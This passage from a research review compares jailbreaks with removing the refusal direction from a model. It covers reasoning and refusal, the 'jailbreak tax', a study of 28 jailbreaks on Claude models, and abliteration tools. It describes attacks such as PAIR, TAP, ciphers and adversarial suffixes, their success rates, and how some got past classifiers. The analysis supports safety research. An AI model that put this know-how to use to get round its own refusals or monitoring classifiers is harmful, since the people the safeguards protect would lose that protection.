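Reasoning supported refusal in the steering experiments, but in the work on the cliff and on self-supplied excuses, refusal disappeared during or just after the reasoning. The choice of model can't fully explain this difference, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in both groups of studies.

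The choice of requests explains much of the difference between the two findings. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, and held the reasoning from those refusals fixed. Yin and colleagues were looking for the cause of harmful answers, so they were interested in cases where the reasoning had ended in compliance. Both findings would follow if a chain of thought tends to preserve whichever outcome it is heading towards. The 48% compliance with reused reasoning supports this, since the same model's reasoning worked against refusal in that case.

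This would also resolve an apparent contradiction. The model refused more when Yin and colleagues cut its reasoning short, but complied more when Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning can add refusals only where the model would otherwise have complied, and Yang and colleagues' steering study included no such requests. The study also compared two steered conditions, one of which kept reasoning that had already led to a refusal.

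This model's refusal rate before any intervention depends on how researchers measure it. In the steering study by Yang and colleagues, it refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests, but Yin and colleagues recorded 32% attack success on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, whereas sampling would sometimes produce a different opening, which can matter a lot in this model. The two teams also used different versions of the Llama Guard judge. The 32-point difference is a reason not to compare their percentages closely.

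Some of the disagreement reflects differences between models. In one study that used the same requests and judges for both models, switching reasoning on made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and Qwen3-8B comply more. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policy, while the developers of the distilled DeepSeek models describe no such training. That training probably matters, but nobody has compared where refusal is lost in otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

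### What a reading at one position can miss

In a chat model, the assistant-start tokens are a natural place to measure refusal. A reasoning model has at least three candidate places: the end of the prompt, the reasoning itself and the tokens that close the reasoning. Measuring at the end of the prompt would miss dilution and any later excuse for complying. Measuring at the closing tokens could show that the signal was low, but not whether it had faded gradually, dropped at the last moment or never formed.

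Averaging over the reasoning doesn't solve this. Suppose the projection is 7 for 995 tokens and falls to 2 for the last five. The average is 6.975, so it barely reflects the drop that may decide the answer. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* similarly concluded that neither a reading at the last position nor an average over the sequence was reliable enough for detecting jailbreaks.

The direction may also differ between the end of the prompt and the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that their directions for the two generally had low cosine similarity at the same layer. As with the harm directions described earlier, this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, but it does mean that the projection onto one direction can fall without the other falling.

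Measuring the projection onto the refusal direction would miss the content of the text, whichever position was chosen. Once the model has written a justification for complying, that justification can influence later tokens through attention, whatever the projection was when the model wrote it. A test of the strong account that restores the refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore has to let the model generate its reasoning again. If a jailbreak had lowered the signal there and a researcher restored it but kept the old reasoning, the model might still comply. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the signal had played no part.

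## Are jailbroken answers worse than answers from a model with refusal removed?

Restoring the refusal signal tests the strong account inside a model. The account also predicts that a jailbroken model will answer about as well as the same model with its refusal direction ablated, unless the prompt has some other effect.

Jailbroken answers could be worse for several reasons. Decoding a cipher makes the task harder, a long prompt may distract the model from the question, and a role-play prompt may call for a character who answers badly. The jailbreak may also leave some refusal in place, which might produce a vague answer instead of a refusal, and ablation might have removed that vagueness too. So a drop in quality shows that the jailbreak and the ablation differ, but not how.

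### Separating willingness from ability

One paper reported that translating harmful requests into a little-used language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this for *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, most of the answers were empty or incoherent, and they began to suspect that jailbreaks make answers worse.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* had people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they gave the attacker what the request asked for. A judge that searched for stock refusal phrases overestimated these ratings by 0.48 on average. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, overestimated them by only 0.01, because it also scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

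A low StrongREJECT score can mean that a model was unwilling to help or that it was unable to. To measure ability alone, Souly and colleagues ran two tests in which refusal hardly matters. They gave Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B retrained to answer harmful requests, 313 such requests with each of 37 jailbreaks applied. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

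The Dolphin test is close to the comparison we want because Dolphin has little refusal left to remove. If a jailbreak makes its answers worse, the prompt must be doing something other than removing refusal. The link between removing refusals and damaging answers is less certain, because Souly and colleagues measured refusal in the ordinary models by searching for stock phrases. A jailbreak that turned replies into gibberish would have counted as very good at removing refusal while making the answers terrible.

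### Accuracy on questions with known answers

A judge that rates how convincing an answer is may give a high score to one that is confident but wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by using questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP.

Models don't normally refuse maths problems, so the researchers had to make them do it. For Llama 3.1 models, they either used a system prompt that said to refuse all maths questions or fine-tuned the models on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and used GPT-4o to reword the problems to involve subjects such as weapons or drug trafficking while keeping the same numbers. Odd wording alone might make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only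 the problems that the model could solve in that form.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B has a baseline of 93.9% on the grade-school problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 out of 1,000, and 282 of those answers are right. The jailbreak's success rate is 60%, and the jailbroken accuracy is 282/600, or 47%. The tax is the relative drop from the baseline, (93.9 − 47)/93.9, or about 50%.

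The tax excludes unanswered questions, so a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer isn't mistaken for one that makes answers less accurate. But the baseline covers every question, and the questions a jailbroken model answers could be easier or harder than average. This matters most for jailbreaks that seldom work, such as the many-shot prompts, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in the 70B model. The tax also depends on the question format. A model that guessed at random on four-option biology questions would still be right 25% of the time, so with the 70B model's baseline accuracy of 79.2%, its tax would be only 68%.

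The tax varied widely between attacks. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, removed up to 91% of the 70B model's accuracy on the grade-school problems, leaving it right about 8% of the time. TAP, a related rewriting attack, succeeded about as often as adversarial suffixes on these problems, but its tax was very different and among the highest of any attack. A low tax for suffixes would fit the evidence from inside models, since the refusal direction explains suffixes better than it explains other jailbreaks.

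Many-shot prompts and retraining the model to answer again reduced answer quality only a little, and a system prompt that cancelled the instruction to refuse did not reduce it at all. The drop in quality therefore comes from particular attacks, not from how the researchers made the models refuse.

For most attacks, the tax was about as high in the 405B model as in the 8B and 70B models. Harder problems didn't consistently raise it. On the hardest level of competition maths, PAIR reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 80%, a slightly smaller drop than on the grade-school problems.

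The Claude result is the most relevant to the refusal direction because Claude's refusals came from ordinary safety training. PAIR and TAP both got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. A system prompt that forbids maths may cause refusal in another way. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the usual safety directions had little effect when models were instructed to refuse everything.

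### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much smaller loss in their most capable model. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking Anthropic's deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and adversarial suffixes.

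They ran five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology, on models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker would probably try several ways of asking, so they tried ten for each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark and kept the best score, and did the same for the baseline without a jailbreak. Their measure of loss is nearly the same as the jailbreak tax, except that it counts every question, so a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer.

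The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one, for the least capable model and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
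| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

The average loss was 33.1% in Haiku and 7.7% in Opus. Without CloningScenarios, the Opus average would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios is the least reliable of the five benchmarks. Every score on it without a jailbreak is a multiple of 1/33, so it probably had only 33 questions.

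Jailbreaks lowered accuracy more on questions that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured that need by how much accuracy improved when models reasoned before answering, which was 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. The average loss from jailbreaks across all models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. In the more capable models, the ranking of benchmarks by loss closely matched their ranking by need for reasoning, but five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in subject and length.

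Longer jailbreaks also tended to come with larger losses. The number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss. Ciphers add the most tokens, but the correlation also held within each group, at 0.59 among the ciphers and 0.72 among the other jailbreaks.

This may mean that long prompts distract models from the question. If so, the same distraction might also lower the refusal signal, since Hu and colleagues found that attention to the harmful request falls as several kinds of jailbreak become more effective. In that case, the strong account would be right about why the model stopped refusing, even though its answers were worse than an ablated model's.

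The benchmark questions were harmless, so the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. The losses therefore mainly measure the side effects of the jailbreak prompts. Some losses may come from refusals, because a model can refuse a harmless question if the prompt around it looks like an attack.

Jailbreaks lowered a research agent's scores in a preliminary test, and refusal can't explain the drop because the test used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The agent had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by calling tools and delegating work to other agents. It averaged 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks cut that score by an average of 40.0%. The same model lost between 8% and 15% on the ordinary benchmarks.

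Five of the nine jailbreaks were ciphers, and for these the researchers told the agent to keep working in the cipher throughout, which it did only part of the time. So the 40% figure partly reflects a difficult extra instruction. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a many-shot jailbreak, which includes many examples and doesn't use a cipher. Many-shot prompts had barely lowered Llama's scores on exam questions, so the damage from a jailbreak depends on the task as well as the attack.

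### Why larger models lost less in only one of the studies

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they tested different attacks. A cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. More thinking also seems to help. By the same calculation as before, Opus 4.6 lost about 11.4% without maximum thinking effort and 7.7% with it.

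Rewriting is different because it can change the question before the target model reads it. If a number disappears from a maths problem, a better model can't recover it. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study needed another model to rewrite the question, so the study left out the most damaging attacks from 2025. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested suffixes only on the smaller models and didn't test ciphers on the 405B model, so rewriting and translation had more influence on the 405B model's results.

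Rewriting a question may lower accuracy even without garbling it, though. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the model that rewrites questions for TAP to preserve each question's essential content, and TAP still reduced accuracy on the hardest maths problems by over 40%. The rewriting model may not have followed the instruction, or the story around the question may have been distracting.

The jailbreaks without ciphers provide little evidence that more capable models generally lose less. In the Claude models, the loss from injected instructions and role-play dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed below 10%. The loss from suffixes was near zero in every model. Most of the further improvement was on the cipher jailbreaks.

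Keeping the best of ten ways of asking may also have favoured the stronger models. No approach was best in most cases, but asking for the answer directly was most often best for Haiku (26% of cases), and telling the model to decode the prompt first was most often best for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking (34%). Nikolić and colleagues did no comparable search, so their tests were less likely to find the best a larger model could still do.

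### What ablation costs

These losses count against the strong account only if ablation does less damage than the jailbreaks. In ordinary chat models, it usually does. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after ablation, and apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, nearly all the changes were small enough to be due to chance. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They note that the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

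*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points in six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ablating a random direction, as a control, changed it by at most 0.6 points. However, each model could write only four tokens per answer, so the test couldn't detect damage to long reasoning. This limit matters because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation typically lowered reasoning models' scores by 5% to 30%.

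The damage also depends on how the ablation is done. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares tools that edit a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. On grade-school maths, two tools that make a single edit each lowered accuracy by an average of less than 0.3 percentage points across three models. A third tool, Heretic, which searches for the best settings, lowered it by an average of 7.8 points. About four-fifths of this came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose accuracy fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. One of the simpler tools raised the same model's accuracy to 72.4%. The simpler tools might have done less damage because they removed less refusal, but Young gives refusal rates only for Heretic, so the paper doesn't show whether they did.

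Young's larger comparison, published in 2026, covers 42 edited versions of ten models. It includes one method that removes several directions and one that doesn't use a direction. The table lists its results alongside the others.

| Comparison | Test | Change after refusal removal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, largest model in each of five families | MMLU | −1.4 to +0.1 |
| The same models | Grade-school maths | −0.7 to +1.5 |
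| The same models | TruthfulQA | −3.5 to −1.0 |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, six models | MMLU | −2.1 to +0.7 |
| Young (2025), three models and three tools | Grade-school maths | −18.8 to +1.5 |
| Young (2026), 42 edited models | Average of five benchmarks | −4.2 to +0.9 |

Removing refusal more thoroughly can lower a model's benchmark scores much more. Some models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an ordinary edit to the weights leaves part of the refusal direction in place. When Young corrected for this in Gemma 4 31B, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points, but the model's benchmark average ended up 21.4 points below the original, and its score on one coding test fell by 53 points. If a jailbroken Gemma lost 20 points, its answers could look worse than those of a model with the ordinary edit but about as good as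 those of a model with the corrected edit.

Removing refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. In Young's main comparison of edited models, a classifier judged only 75.1% of the answers that weren't refusals to be harmful. Young also cites a study in which removing a direction raised the models' unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but their score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

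Exam scores can miss other kinds of damage. In an example from *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), the original model replied that it couldn't send an email, while the ablated version replied that it had sent one. A direction that affects how a model responds to harmful requests may also affect whether its answers reflect what it can't do. An ablated model is therefore an imperfect guide to how a model would answer if only refusal were removed.

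### A matched comparison

No published test appears to compare the accuracy of jailbroken and ablated versions of the same model on the same questions with the same judge. Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with several jailbreaks on HarmBench, but only by success rate, and methods with the same success rate can produce answers of very different quality. In Qwen 7B, ablation succeeded on 79.2% of requests and suffixes tailored to each request on 79.5%.

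Comparing losses across studies is a poor substitute for testing both methods under the same conditions. The gap between a 91% loss in Llama 3.1 70B under PAIR and a 0.4-point loss in Llama-3 70B after ablation is so large that removing the refusal direction alone almost certainly can't explain the damage from PAIR. A loss of 5% or 10% is much harder to interpret because the models, questions and prompt formats differ. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, ran their benchmarks without the chat template that jailbreaks normally go through.

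The same judge has to rate both sets of answers because judges differ in how much an answer's style affects their ratings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) rewrote the answers to 150 questions in a sad, cheerful, angry or fearful tone, and their quality ratings changed by amounts that varied between judges. A persona also changes the tone of an answer, so its rating might fall even if the content were just as good. Using questions with known answers avoids much of this problem.

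The reworded maths problems from *The Jailbreak Tax* would suit a matched test, because ordinary safety training makes a model refuse them and each one has a correct answer. Researchers could measure accuracy in three conditions: the ablated model with the plain problem, the ablated model with the jailbroken prompt, and the original model with the jailbroken prompt. For a fair comparison, they would have to use the same problems in all three conditions and report how many the model refused in each.

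Suppose the ablated model solves 80% of the plain problems and 60% of the jailbroken ones. The jailbreak prompt then lowers accuracy by 20 points even though the model has no refusal direction to suppress. If the original model also solves 60% of the jailbroken problems, the prompt's side effects can account for the whole loss. If the original model solves only 45%, ablation has prevented a further 15-point loss, perhaps by removing some leftover reluctance.

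### Why a small loss says little about the mechanism

Even if a jailbroken model answered as well as a model with the refusal direction removed, the jailbreak might not have acted through that direction. For example, software that restricts a model's output to an answer letter prevents it from refusing without changing the refusal signal or which letter the model ranks highest.

A prompt could strengthen a model's tendency to answer until it outweighs an unchanged refusal signal. This would not necessarily make the answer worse. Many-shot prompts reduce Llama 3.1's accuracy only slightly, but this result fits two explanations equally well, that the model learns to answer from the examples or that its refusal signal weakens.

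A jailbreak prompt may also do little damage to accuracy because it has little effect on the model. If Claude ignores an old suffix, for example, its accuracy won't change, but it will presumably still refuse harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues measured lost accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak worked, and most of their 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's current classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations with Claude. The study's most effective attack on the classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum thinking effort. But an attack can get past a separate classifier without changing the model's own refusal signal, so this small loss is not evidence about the refusal direction.

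A jailbreak and ablation can also differ in ways that exam questions don't measure. A persona might leave a model's knowledge intact but change its recommendations, much as steering towards the Assistant replaced harmful advice with harmless advice. The jailbroken and ablated models could then get the same score on a biology exam but give very different help to someone planning a crime.
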